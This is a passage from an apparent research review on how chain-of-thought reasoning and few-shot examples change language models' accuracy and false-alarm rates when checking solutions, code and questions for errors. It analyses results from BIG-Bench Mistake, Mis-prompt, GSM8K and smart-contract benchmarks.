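Another of the study's scores rules out false alarms as the main cause. Tyen and colleagues also measured how well each method predicts whether a solution's final answer is wrong, counting any flag as a prediction of "wrong". They scored this with a weighted average F1. Always answering "flawed" earns 78, because its F1 is 2 × 0.85 / 1.85, or 0.92, on the wrong answers, which make up 85% of the total, and 0 on the right ones, and 0.85 × 0.92 is 0.78.

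GPT-4 scored 23.96 on logical deduction when it reasoned about each step, whereas a judge that flagged too much would have scored about 78. GPT-4's score implies that it flagged at most 49 of the 255 solutions with wrong answers, yet it was also wrong about all six sound solutions. A judge that flags so few flawed solutions is unlikely to flag every sound one. The most likely explanation, inferred from the published scores, is that many replies ended without a verdict that the scoring program could read, and the program counted them as failures on both kinds of solution. If so, the largest loss in the study is at least partly a problem of answer extraction and is weak evidence about logical deduction itself.

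The 78 is also useful for judging the other results. Ten of GPT-4's 15 scores on this measure (five tasks, three methods) are above 78, but only the 95.03 for reasoning per step on shuffled objects exceeds 78 by more than 8 points.

An imperfect checker can still be worth using. Tyen and colleagues simulated checkers of varying accuracy and had PaLM 2 redo its solution from the step the checker flagged. For most tasks, once the checker located mistakes with about 60 to 70% accuracy, PaLM 2 was more likely to fix a wrong answer than to spoil a right one. GPT-4 reached that range on shuffled objects with every method and on logical deduction when it gave one verdict per step, but no method reached it on the other three tasks.

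### Many small chances to be wrong

GPT-4's accuracy on solutions without mistakes mostly fell as its output grew longer. Tyen and colleagues suggest this is because each call has some chance of reporting a mistake, so more calls per solution make at least one false report more likely.

Suppose a checker wrongly flags 5% of sound steps. It passes all ten steps of a sound solution with probability 0.95^10, or about 0.60, so it raises a false alarm on about 40% of sound ten-step solutions. That rate would be 24% at the average length of the shuffled-objects solutions (5.4 steps) and 72% at the average length of the bracket solutions (24.5 steps). To keep false alarms to at most 10% of sound solutions, the checker could wrongly flag only about 1% of sound steps in ten-step solutions, and about 0.4% in 25-step solutions.

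Repeated checks also catch more flawed solutions, but the checker is worse at telling flawed solutions from sound ones than at telling wrong steps from sound ones. Suppose it flags 60% of wrong steps and 5% of sound ones, which is a d' (sensitivity) of 1.90. If a ten-step solution has one wrong step, the checker flags at least one step 75% of the time. It also does so for 40% of ten-step solutions with no errors, so its d' for whole solutions is only 0.92, about half its d' for single steps. Some of the flags in flawed solutions are also on the wrong step. If the sixth step is the wrong one and the checker stops at its first flag, it names that step only 46% of the time.

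*Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026) formalizes the argument for programs that solve puzzles by trial and error. At each point, a checker decides whether the solver should continue or turn back. If the checker misses an error, the solver loses time but can still find the solution, whereas a false alarm can make it abandon the only path there. The tolerable false-alarm rate therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of checks.

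The 40% assumes that a checker's false alarms are independent. In practice they cluster, as Pandit and colleagues' results on olympiad proofs show. They had 29 checkers, including GPT-5, label every step, and they rejected any solution with a flagged step. GPT-5's balanced accuracy and Balanced F1 imply that its success rates on sound and flawed steps were 94% and 79%, but not which rate belongs to which. So GPT-5 flagged at least 6% of the sound steps. The solutions average 9.3 steps, so independent errors at that rate would cause it to reject about 42% of the sound solutions. The same two scores for whole solutions imply a false-alarm rate of at most 14%. Part of the gap may arise because many sound steps belong to flawed solutions, where a false alarm can't cause a sound solution to be rejected. For a given false-alarm rate per step, the figure that assumes independence is best read as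 a ceiling.

*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes a system for the International Mathematical Olympiad that accepts a proof only if a step-by-step checker passes it five times. If the runs were independent, a checker that misses a given error 30% of the time would miss it in all five runs only 0.2% of the time. But a 10% chance of a false alarm on each run would become a 41% chance of at least one over five runs. To counter this, the model rereads each reported problem before acting on it. The paper says that the checker seldom misses critical errors and that what it marks as critical "almost always needs some revision", but gives no rates for either.

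### Reasoning adds false alarms of its own

The number of calls can't be the whole explanation. The two step-by-step methods make the same number of calls, and GPT-4 did far worse on sound solutions when it also had to reason. If checks are independent, the false-alarm rate for a single step is 1 minus the nth root of the share of sound solutions that pass, where n is the number of steps. For GPT-4 this gives:

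| Task | One verdict per step | Reasoning per step |
|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 14% | 23% |
| Dyck languages | 1.0% | 7.8% |

These figures are rough because they use the average length of all solutions in a task and include only a few dozen sound solutions per task. Logical deduction has too few sound solutions to include. Still, on three of the four tasks, the written check itself made GPT-4 much more likely to flag a sound step.

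*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) tested models with and without written reasoning on detecting unsafe text and detecting answers that a source document does not support. The study used the probability each model gave its verdict, so the threshold for flagging an item could be varied. At the ordinary threshold, reasoning raised accuracy. At a stricter threshold, where only 1% of safe texts were wrongly flagged, a Llama model trained to detect unsafe text caught 40.0% of unsafe texts without reasoning and 13.8% with it.

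This happened because reasoning made the model overconfident. It pushed the probabilities towards 0 or 1 even when the verdict was wrong, so a strict threshold could no longer separate correct flags from false ones. In one case, the model's estimate of the chance that a harmless text was unsafe rose from 9% before reasoning to 99% afterwards. Combining the scores produced with and without reasoning recovered most of the benefit of each. A step-by-step checker of long solutions has to work at about that 1% rate, so overconfidence could also explain GPT-4's losses on correct solutions. Nobody seems to have tested this on step checking.

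Merely asking for an explanation can have a similar effect. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) had GPT-4o judge 164 correct and 164 buggy Python functions. With a yes-or-no prompt, it rejected 26.2% of the correct functions and accepted 2.4% of the buggy ones. When the prompt also asked for an explanation after the verdict, it rejected 58.5% of the correct functions and accepted none of the buggy ones. With the log-linear correction, d' went from 2.6 to 2.5, so GPT-4o was no better at telling correct code from buggy code. The criterion c (the verdict threshold) dropped from −0.65 to −1.48, which means it was more inclined to reject code. Because the verdict came first, the request for an explanation must have caused the change, rather than the explanation itself.

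*Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025) found that GPT-4o accepted 85.4% of correct functions, up from 52.4%, when it had to summarise the requirement and the code's behaviour and compare them. The experiment included no buggy code, so a prompt that only made GPT-4o more lenient could have produced the same improvement.

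### Checks that only defend a verdict

A written check is useful only if the model actually checks the work in it. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines the mistakes that Qwen3-8B, an open model, made when checking mathematical solutions paragraph by paragraph. When it missed an error, it had often repeated the faulty line without recalculating. In one case, it accepted a solution that simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44, although the right answer is x + 59. When it rejected sound work, it had often treated a matter of style as an error of reasoning. In both kinds of failure, the text seemed to justify a verdict that the model had already reached.

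To test this, Zhou and colleagues had the model check each of up to 500 flawed solutions 16 times, and kept the solutions where it found the error in some checks and missed it in others. They then compared the model's internal state between those two kinds of checks, at the line break just before it discussed the wrong step. They averaged the differences to get a direction. Adding this direction to the model's state at each line break made the model stricter, and adding one built from correct solutions made it more lenient. So the model's leaning towards accepting or rejecting a step is at least partly present before it starts writing about that step.

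When applied to every solution, this steering made the model stricter, so it caught more errors but also rejected more sound solutions. Zhou and colleagues therefore first used a small probe to guess whether a solution was sound, then steered the model in the matching direction. On *ProcessBench*, a small Qwen model steered this way scored 3.7 F1 points higher than a method that samples several checks and combines them, and it used a quarter of the computation. The gain came from the new information in the probe's guess, since moving the threshold alone only traded one kind of mistake for the other.

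Some checkers are too lenient. On the olympiad proofs of Pandit and colleagues, GPT-4.1 was about as lenient as Llama-3.3-70B. It flagged only about 20% of the flawed solutions, even with chances to flag an error throughout each one. Repeated checks help little when a model flags errors so rarely.

*When the Chain Breaks* (2026) compared its own step-by-step method for diagnosing reasoning errors with the BIG-Bench Mistake prompt. The BIG-Bench prompt had slightly higher precision on most samples. On one sample that clearly showed the trade-off between precision and recall, the new method had a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.87, giving it an F1 of 0.71 against the BIG-Bench prompt's 0.60. Many of the new method's false alarms came in bursts that followed from a few core statements, so a person could clear a whole burst by checking the statement that caused it.

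### Where chain-of-thought pays in general

Most of the evidence on when CoT helps comes from question answering rather than error finding. Sprague and colleagues searched 4,642 papers from three conferences in 2024 and found 110 that compared CoT with direct answers, in 1,218 experiments. CoT raised average scores by 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words or tracking objects, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, the average was 56.1 without CoT and 56.8 with it.

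The paper's own experiments, on 20 datasets with 14 models, showed the same pattern. CoT raised scores by up to 66.9 points on grade-school mathematics and 41.6 on a harder mathematics set, but by almost nothing on commonsense or reading comprehension. On the MMLU exam, up to 95% of the total gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the reply.

To find out why, Sprague and colleagues split problem-solving into making a plan and carrying it out. Models wrote a plan as a short program or a set of logical formulas, then answered directly from the plan, worked through it in writing, or had software run it. The plan alone brought little of the gain. Most came from working through the steps and tracking the results, which software did better than the model in most settings. For error-finding, this suggests that running a calculation will be more reliable than asking a model to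 reason about it.

The study has two limits. CoT uses more computing than a direct answer, and Sprague and colleagues point out that a fair comparison would give both the same amount. Also, nearly all the datasets test answering rather than judging. The closest tasks to judging in the survey are essay scoring, where two papers found no improvement from CoT, and dialogue rating, where CoT helped a lot on one proprietary dataset.

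### When reasoning invents a rule

CoT can also hurt when the model must work out an unstated rule. Jin, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025, earlier titled *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*), using chess, poker, dice and blackjack. Each game mixed ordinary rules with invented ones, such as a chess piece that moves in a straight line and then shifts one square diagonally. The models saw a short record of play and had to state the rules. GPT-4o judged whether each answer matched the real rule, by majority over three tries.

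Most models scored over 90% on the ordinary rules. On the hidden ones, the four models with built-in reasoning did worse than the four without. For one hidden chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored between 55% and 65%, while the reasoning models scored below 25%. These are different models, so the gap could come from their training as well as from reasoning. *The Curse of CoT* (2025) found that chain-of-thought prompts also lowered accuracy on some tasks where models had to learn from examples.

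Jin and colleagues describe reasoning as a series of updates to a belief. If e_k is the distance between the model's belief and the truth after step k, then

e_k = (1 − γ_k α_k) e_{k−1} − γ_k ε_k

Here γ_k is how far the model's belief moves at step k, α_k is how relevant the question generated at that step is to the problem (from −1 to 1), and ε_k is random error in the answer. A relevant question shrinks the existing error, an irrelevant one leaves it unchanged, and a misleading one (negative α_k) increases it. Every step also adds some noise. In this model, the reasoning has a best length, after which further steps do more harm than good.

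The equation describes how an early mistake can survive in a long chain, but it doesn't by itself prove that a best length exists. If γ and α are the same at every step, the expected squared error moves steadily towards a fixed level and never turns back up. A turning point requires something to change along the way, such as the questions getting worse.

The failures that Jin and colleagues read fit that description. In most settings, over 80% of them came from answering a sub-question wrongly. The most common mistake was doing arithmetic on things that aren't numbers, such as card suits. Others were generalising from too few examples and inventing rules with no support in the record. It helped to have the models list the pieces or cards, propose rules, test them against the examples, and stop within 1,000 tokens (word fragments). This procedure added 20 to 40 points on several hidden rules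 in chess and dice, and in most games it put the reasoning models ahead of the others. So the harm came from how the models reasoned, and a better procedure could undo it.

### Which kinds of error should gain

No study seems to have measured the CoT gain separately for each kind of error, so the rest of this section is inference from the results above. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025) sorts errors into categories that would suit such a study, including knowledge errors (a wrong fact or theorem), logical errors (a bad premise or a gap in the argument) and calculation errors.

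Checking step by step should help most with errors in calculation and in tracking a changing state, because the model can redo the work and compare. The shuffled-objects results fit this well, but the arithmetic results fit only in part. With reasoning at each step, each of the three models located a larger share of the arithmetic mistakes: GPT-4 rose from 41.6% to 44.5%, GPT-3.5 from 12.2% to 16.8%, and PaLM 2 from 2.9% to 22.3%. But all three also accepted far fewer sound solutions, with PaLM 2's share falling from 94% to 29%. Reasoning also made GPT-4 worse on the word-sorting task, which is as mechanical as any in the set. Being able to check a step by calculation seems to help models find errors, but it doesn't keep false alarms low.

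Checking step by step should do little to help a model find factual errors. If a solution gives the wrong date for a treaty, a model that knows the date can flag the error immediately, and one that doesn't won't learn it by writing more. Reasoning can still expose a wrong fact that contradicts something else in the work. Checking step by step should also help little with overall judgments, such as whether an essay is good, and the essay-scoring results are consistent with this.

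The effect of step-by-step checking is hardest to predict for logical errors. CoT gains on logic questions are about half the size of those on mathematics. Reasoning can also make a judge too strict, as with the models that demanded certainty in Kirkpatrick and Sterken's study. The risk of false alarms is probably greatest in work where the standard is unwritten, because the model has to supply a rule before it can find a breach. In the games, long chains of reasoning readily produced rules that didn't exist.

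One recent result doesn't fit this scheme. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested newer models on BIG-Bench Mistake, including Qwen3-30B with and without built-in reasoning. The reasoning version did much better on word sorting (50.8% against 2.8%), Dyck languages (38.1% against 15.2%) and logical deduction (76.8% against 57.2%). The two versions were within one percentage point of each other on arithmetic and shuffled objects, where calculation matters most.

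The version without built-in reasoning may have written out its calculations without being asked, which would hide a gain on those tasks. The improvement on logical deduction also makes it less likely that GPT-4's collapse there in 2023 was caused by the type of error. To settle this, someone would have to give one model the same flawed and sound solutions with and without a request for reasoning, and report recall for each type of error alongside a single false-alarm rate.

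## When do worked examples help, and when do they hurt?

Asking for reasoning changes how a model works through an item, while a worked example can also change how the model interprets the task and the form of its answer. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, few-shot prompts raised the scores of the Vicuna models and lowered that of GPT-3.5. Experiments that isolate the examples suggest several reasons why they can help or hurt. Most of these experiments use arithmetic or text classification, so they provide only indirect evidence about error-finding, but one tests error-finding itself.

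### When the prompt doesn't state the task

*Mis-prompt* (Zeng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models detect errors in a question without being told to look for them. For example, one question asks which Shakespeare play ends with Frodo Baggins casting the One Ring into Mount Doom. The 14 kinds of error include misspellings, missing details, false facts and fallacies. The test has about 1,470 flawed questions and an equal number of sound ones from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. In the setting without examples, the prompt contained only the question. GPT-4o, which was also one of the 13 models in the study, graded each reply on whether it stated outright that the question contained an error.

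The table gives F1 for six of the models. The last column is for the paper's "CoT" prompt, which combines an instruction to think step by step with one to check the question for mistakes and report them.

| Model | Question only | One example | Three examples | Instruction to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.54 | 85.63 | 82.70 | 82.19 |
| Claude 3.5 | 63.98 | 88.19 | 86.59 | 83.24 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 55.13 | 68.88 | 71.31 | 72.93 |
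| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 57.78 | 75.36 | 85.32 | 85.74 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 43.60 | 69.10 | 66.56 | 72.20 |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 32.41 | 45.40 | 49.88 | 67.59 |

Adding one example to the prompt raised all 13 models' scores and nearly doubled GPT-4o's. The paper's scores by kind of error help show whether GPT-4o got better at finding errors or only flagged more readily. Those scores match whole numbers of questions only if they cover just the flawed questions. On that reading, GPT-4o flagged 418 of the 1,470 flawed questions when the prompt contained only the question. Its overall F1 of 43.54 then implies 32 false alarms. Its recall was therefore 28% and its false-alarm rate about 2%, which gives a d' (sensitivity) of 1.45 and a very high threshold for flagging.

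With one example, an F1 of 85.63 requires a recall of at least 75% and a false-alarm rate of at most 34%. Every combination of rates that produces this score has a d' of 2.1 or more. The example therefore made GPT-4o flag questions much more readily and also separate flawed questions from sound ones better. The improvement in separation may be partly an artefact, because GPT-4o wrote the flawed questions and the sound ones came from another source, so differences in style could reveal which were flawed.

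Some of the gain from worked examples comes from wording. When graduate students rescored a tenth of the test by hand, GPT-4o's F1 for saying that there was an error was 21.69 with no example, 83.87 with one and 80.15 with three. The automatic grader's scores followed the same pattern, but its score without examples was twice as high. By the students' scoring, GPT-4o's F1 for trying to explain the error was 40.43 with no example, so many of its replies evidently dealt with the problem without announcing it. The worked example opens its answer with "Your question contains an error", which is exactly what the scoring rule requires.

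A plain instruction to check does about as well as examples. One or three examples gave the best detection score for seven of the 13 models, and the instruction gave the best for the other six. When models also had to correct the error properly, the instruction did better for nine. A normal error-finding prompt already contains such an instruction, so adding an example to one is unlikely to produce a 42-point gain. The study didn't test the instruction without also asking for step-by-step thinking, so it can't show what examples would add to a vanilla prompt.

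A prompt can state the task but not the standard, as when a model is asked whether a tweet is sarcastic but has to decide how much irony counts. *TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) compared direct answers with several ways of prompting for reasoning on five text-classification sets, with no worked examples. On SST-2, where the model labels short texts as positive or negative, zero-shot CoT changed no model's score by more than 2.4 points. On sarcasm, it raised Qwen3-8B's macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each class) from 31.97 to 52.99 and lowered Llama-3.1-8B's from 62.14 to 52.21. GPT-5.2's score rose only slightly, from 74.95 to 75.25.

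Small models on subjective tasks had the largest CoT gains but also some of the largest losses, and Guo and colleagues conclude that large models benefit more consistently. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B was only 32% accurate on sarcasm, where random guessing between the two labels would average 50%. This suggests a strong lean towards one label. A few labelled tweets might correct such a lean with less compute than reasoning does, but the benchmark doesn't test that.

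### Format that looks like skill

Examples also show a model how to format its answer. If the scoring program recognises only that format, examples can raise the score without improving the model's judgement.

*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* measured this on the GSM8K word problems. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B one to 16 solved problems from the dataset, each ending in four hash signs and the answer. They scored the same solutions twice, once with a program that searched for the hash signs followed by a number, and once with a second prompt that asked the model for only its final answer.

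| Examples | Accuracy, pattern search | Replies with no readable answer, pattern search | Accuracy, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 96.5% | 86.9% |
| 2 | 14.7% | 82.4% | 85.8% |
| 4 | 52.8% | 39.9% | 87.6% |
| 8 | 72.9% | 16.1% | 86.4% |
| 16 | 81.1% | 4.6% | 84.5% |

When scored with the pattern search, Qwen seems to learn arithmetic from the examples. Scoring with the second prompt shows that it could already do the arithmetic and does slightly worse with 16 examples than with one. The examples taught it to write hash signs. Llama-3.1-8B shows the same gap, scoring 10.6% with the pattern search and 78.0% with the second prompt when given one example.

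In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in two widely used evaluation frameworks, which score GSM8K by taking the last number in a reply. Models prompted without examples often put the answer in a LaTeX box and then keep writing, so the last number may not be the answer. When the researchers scored the boxed number instead, prompts without examples beat all the few-shot settings they had scored with the old rule.

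They also blanked out parts of the examples, still scoring with the old rule. Replacing the questions with "xxx" reduced accuracy somewhat, and replacing the worked answers as well reduced it further. The examples still gave some benefit as long as the phrase "So the answer is" remained. When that phrase was removed too, scores fell to the level of a prompt with no examples. So under that rule, much of the examples' value came from showing the model how to end its reply.

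The same thing could easily happen in error-finding. Suppose a program searches each reply for "Verdict: FLAWED" and counts everything else as a pass. A model that writes "there's a slip in step 3" gets no credit for noticing it. Adding examples would then raise both recall and the false-alarm rate, since correct and incorrect flags alike would become readable. The model would seem to have lowered its threshold for flagging errors, although its judgments hadn't changed. Counting unreadable replies separately would show whether this had happened.

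### When examples impose a foreign style

Even when answers are extracted reliably, examples can lower a score. The GSM8K experiments compared three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with examples drawn at random and results averaged over ten runs. The example columns show each model's best score with any number of examples from one to 16.

| Model | No examples | "Let's think step by step" | Examples from the dataset | Examples in the model's own words |
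|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% | 83.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% | 89.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% | 77.7% |

Mathstral, a model tuned for mathematics by its developer, lost almost 10 points when its prompt included example solutions from the dataset. It lost almost nothing when the examples were solutions it had written itself. The loss therefore can't be explained by the prompt's length or the mere presence of examples, and is probably due to the style of the dataset's solutions. The researchers describe a trade-off in which an example guides the model but also distracts it, because it has to match the example's style and format. A model that already reasons well gains little from the guidance but is still distracted.

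Qwen's score fell much less with dataset examples than the paper's text suggests. Its best score with those examples is 83.4% in the text, but the paper's results include 87.6%, only a point below the score without examples.

Llama gained 13 points from the dataset's worked examples and 14 from a one-sentence instruction to think step by step. Without a prompt to reason, Llama sometimes gives an answer first and justifies it afterwards. On a problem about mixing fruit drinks, it first answered 16 litres, reached the correct total of 15 in its working, and then returned to 16. The dataset's examples corrected this about as well as the instruction did. Llama's own solutions were worse examples because they had the same problem, but they improved when Llama wrote them with the instruction in its prompt. Using sixteen of these improved solutions as examples raised its score to 84.4%, its best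 result.

After correcting the answer extraction, Cheng and colleagues tested a wider range of models on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set. For the stronger models, prompts with eight examples seldom beat prompts with none, whether the examples were chosen at random or with any of several published selection methods. The few gains were around 0.2 points. Examples with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max, which are stronger models, worked better than the usual ones but still rarely beat a prompt with no examples.

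Older and weaker models did gain from worked examples, including LLaMA2-7B, Qwen-7B and LLaMA3.2-1B. Size alone doesn't explain this, because Qwen2.5-1.5B is smaller than LLaMA2-7B and did best without examples. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the weaker models lack reasoning patterns that newer ones acquired in training, and that the examples supply them.

To find out why strong models gain nothing from worked examples, Cheng and colleagues damaged the examples, either by replacing half the word fragments with "XXX" or by shuffling the words. In most settings the Qwen2.5 models scored about as well as before, and the largest sometimes did slightly better. They conclude that strong models tend to ignore the examples and follow the instruction.

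Mathstral can't have been ignoring its examples, because they lowered its score by 10 points. The difference may come from the prompts. Every prompt in Cheng and colleagues' tests told the model to reason step by step and put its answer in a box, whereas the dataset prompts that hurt Mathstral relied more on the examples to show what the model should do. Clear instructions might keep examples from hurting a model, but nobody has tested the same models with both kinds of prompt.

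### Copying the last label

Examples can also hurt by giving the model an answer to copy. Rostami (2026), in *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?*, studied models that take both images and text, on tasks such as sorting photographs into four categories. Qwen2-VL-2B got 94% right with no examples. One correctly labelled example cut that to 43%, and with 64 examples accuracy was 38%. The model always answered with a valid label, so the drop didn't come from errors in extracting its answers.

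In three models, the first example caused 86% to 100% of the total drop in accuracy. The models whose replies became malformed lost almost nothing at the first example and declined slowly as the prompt grew. A long prompt may explain this slow decline, but it can't explain the immediate drop in the other three models, which came after a single picture and its label.

Rostami counted how often the model's answer matched the label of the most recent example. For Qwen2-VL-2B, this copy rate rose from 0 with no examples to 0.83 with one. Copying accounts for nearly all the drop in accuracy. With four equally common categories, the example's label is right for a quarter of the pictures. A model that gives that label 83% of the time, and otherwise judges as well as before, would get about 41% right. Shuffling the labels among the examples barely changed accuracy, which suggests the model wasn't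 using the link between the pictures and their labels.

Some models fell less or not at all. Qwen2-VL-7B, from the same family, fell only from 96% to 79% with 16 examples, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B didn't fall. Both could also learn invented labels from the examples, which the smaller model couldn't. Size doesn't explain which models fall, since an 11-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed and a two-billion-parameter SmolVLM held up. Rostami attributes the difference to how developers train models to follow instructions, but the experiments don't vary that training.

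Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading commercial model, also fell sharply, from 88% with no examples to 12% with four, and then partly recovered. These figures are imprecise because they come from a single run on at most 40 pictures, but a fall that large is hard to explain by chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 and two of Amazon's Nova models held steady.

On ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, examples helped even the model that collapsed elsewhere, raising Qwen2-VL-2B's score from 0.18 to 0.29. Rostami's explanation is that these examples gave the model an answer format it lacked, while on photographs they interfered with something it could already do. This fits the results on GSM8K and on flawed questions, where examples helped most when the prompt left something out.

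It is less clear whether text-only judges copy in this way. GPT-4o doesn't seem to have done so on the flawed questions. Its one example contained a flawed question, and copying that verdict 83% of the time would have produced far more false alarms than the 34% its score allows.

### Do examples distort the model's internal state?

One explanation for the harm is that examples push a model's internal state away from the right answer, and that bigger pushes give worse results. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (Ovcharov, 2026) tested this idea on 12 open models with two classification tasks, sorting Ukrainian news by topic and predicting the outcomes of Ukrainian court cases.

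Just before a model answers, its state is a long list of numbers. Ovcharov measured how far examples move it with

shift = 1 − cos(h₀, h₁)

where h₀ is the state without examples, h₁ is the state with them, and cos measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. A shift of 0 means that the direction hasn't changed. The trouble is that few-shot prompts were five to eight times as long as the others, and a longer prompt moves the state whatever it contains. Ovcharov therefore replaced the examples with random text of the same length and measured the shift again. Subtracting this second shift from the first leaves the part that comes from the examples' content.

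In Llama 3.3 70B, the shift was 0.319 with examples and 0.252 with random text, so nearly four-fifths of it was unrelated to the examples' content. In Granite 8B, the figures were 0.610 and 0.087, so most of the shift came from content. Ovcharov writes in the abstract that length accounts for 40% to 79% of the shift, but the paper's table shows this for only three of the 12 models. For the other nine, length accounts for a third or less.

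If examples corrupted the state, models with a larger content shift should have gained less from examples. Instead, they gained more. The rank correlation between content shift and gain was 0.65 on the news task, across the ten models that gave valid answers, and 0.59 on the court cases.

The control matters less to this conclusion than Ovcharov suggests. The paper reports a correlation of 0.20 between the uncorrected shift and the gain on the news task, but recalculating the same rank correlation from its table gives about 0.41. So even without the control, the data are some evidence against distortion. The sample of ten models is also small, and leaving out Granite lowers the 0.65 correlation to 0.50.

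In this study, examples raised accuracy by an average of 23.9 points on news and 3.4 points on court cases. Accuracy fell in only three comparisons, by five news items and two court cases for Llama 3.3 70B and by one court case for Qwen3 14B, and none of these drops is statistically significant. Some of the large gains may again come from better answer formatting, since Mistral 7B scored 6.9% on news without examples, about half of what guessing among seven topics would give.

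Ovcharov also blocked Llama's final position from attending to the examples, which raised its accuracy on news from 55.9% to 59.3%, just above the 58.3% it scored without examples. With the block, Llama got seven more of the 204 items right than with the ordinary few-shot prompt, and two more than with no examples. This is weak evidence that the examples were interfering with Llama's answers.

Rostami's repair experiments give stronger evidence of where a failure arises, at least in models that take images. A small trained add-on, placed where image information enters the language model, raised Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy at learning invented labels for shapes from 39% to 91%. An add-on in the last third of the layers lowered accuracy to 8%, although add-ons of comparable size worked in the early layers. So the model had trouble taking in the examples rather than producing an answer. In the collapse,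 as in Llama's case, examples did little to help a model that made little use of their content.

The random-text control is useful for error-finding even without access to a model's internals. If examples lower a judge's accuracy, an evaluator can replace them with irrelevant text of the same length. If accuracy stays low, the prompt's length caused the drop, and if it recovers, something in the examples did.

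### Number, balance and order

The flawed-questions test is the only one of these experiments that varies the number of examples in an error-finding task. Going from one example to three raised the detection score of ten models and lowered that of three: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and LLaMA-3.2-3B. But the balance of verdicts also changed, because the single example shows a flawed question, while the set of three shows a flawed one, a sound one and another flawed one. A sound example might make a model flag fewer questions, which could lower recall, false alarms or both. With only F1 scores, we can't separate the effect of the number of examples from the effect of their balance.

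Balance deserves attention because the work on *MR-GSM8K* found that the mix of sound and flawed examples swayed verdicts. Order could matter as well if a judge tends to copy the last verdict it has seen. Take the invented judge from earlier and suppose that it copies the last example's verdict on 30% of items and judges the rest as usual:

| Last example | Recall | False-alarm rate | d' | c | F1, half the items flawed |
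|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No copying | 60% | 20% | 1.10 | +0.29 | 0.67 |
| Flawed | 72% | 44% | 0.73 | −0.22 | 0.67 |
| Sound | 42% | 14% | 0.88 | +0.64 | 0.54 |

Copying the last example's verdict lowers the judge's sensitivity whichever verdict it is, because the copied verdict doesn't depend on the item being judged. Copying also shifts the threshold, in a direction that depends on the order of the examples. When the last example is flawed, F1 is exactly what it was without copying, so an evaluator who reports only F1 would miss the loss of sensitivity. When the last example is sound, the same judge seems much worse by F1.

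Both few-shot prompts in the flawed-questions test end with a flawed example. With them, LLaMA-3.2-3B had F1 scores of 69.10 and 66.56, close to the 66.7 it would get by flagging every question. These scores are consistent with the model repeating "Your question contains an error" almost regardless of the question, though F1 alone can't confirm that it did.

To separate these effects, a test could keep the number of examples fixed while changing how many are flawed, then keep the set fixed and reverse its order, reporting recall and the false-alarm rate each time. It should also vary the kinds of error in the examples. The two flawed examples in the three-example prompt contain a missing detail and a false fact, but no spelling mistake. Without examples, GPT-4o flagged only 10 of 293 questions with faulty spelling, grammar or punctuation. The paper doesn't break down the few-shot scores by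 kind of error, so it is unclear whether the two flawed examples made models look for mistakes in general or only for the kinds shown.

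## Do the results hold for bugs in code and mistakes in clinical notes?

Tests on code and clinical notes confirm that the effect of a prompt depends on the model. They also show that results depend heavily on whether the prompt tells the model what counts as a mistake. In software and medicine, a missed mistake can cost money or harm a patient, and every false alarm takes up an expert's time.

### Flaws in smart contracts

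A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain and carries out an agreement automatically, often by moving money. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Reasoning Approaches for Error Detection in Solidity Smart Contracts* tested 16 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 400 contracts, half of them vulnerable, and scored whether the models recognised the vulnerable ones. It used vanilla, CoT and tree-of-thought prompts, none of which included examples. The tree-of-thought prompt told the model to consider several possible flaws and then choose the most likely conclusion.

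Compared with the vanilla prompt, CoT raised recall for 11 of the 16 models and lowered precision for 11. F1 rose for nine and fell for seven. The table shows four models whose results changed in different directions. The false-alarm rates and d' (sensitivity) are calculated from the published precision and recall, assuming the researchers scored all 400 contracts.

| Model | Prompt | Recall | Precision | False-alarm rate | F1 | d' |
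|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Vanilla | 87% | 65% | 47% | 74.4 | 1.21 |
| | CoT | 98% | 55% | 81% | 70.5 | 1.28 |
| | Tree-of-thought | 98% | 54% | 83% | 70.1 | 1.20 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Vanilla | 66% | 68% | 32% | 67.0 | 0.89 |
| | CoT | 87% | 70% | 38% | 77.5 | 1.45 |
| | Tree-of-thought | 84% | 70% | 36% | 76.1 | 1.33 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Vanilla | 84% | 65% | 46% | 73.3 | 1.11 |
| | CoT | 70% | 65% | 37% | 67.5 | 0.85 |
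| | Tree-of-thought | 59% | 65% | 32% | 62.0 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.2 | Vanilla | 99% | 54% | 83% | 70.3 | 1.39 |
| | CoT | 94% | 59% | 64% | 73.0 | 1.22 |
| | Tree-of-thought | 93% | 62% | 57% | 74.5 | 1.30 |

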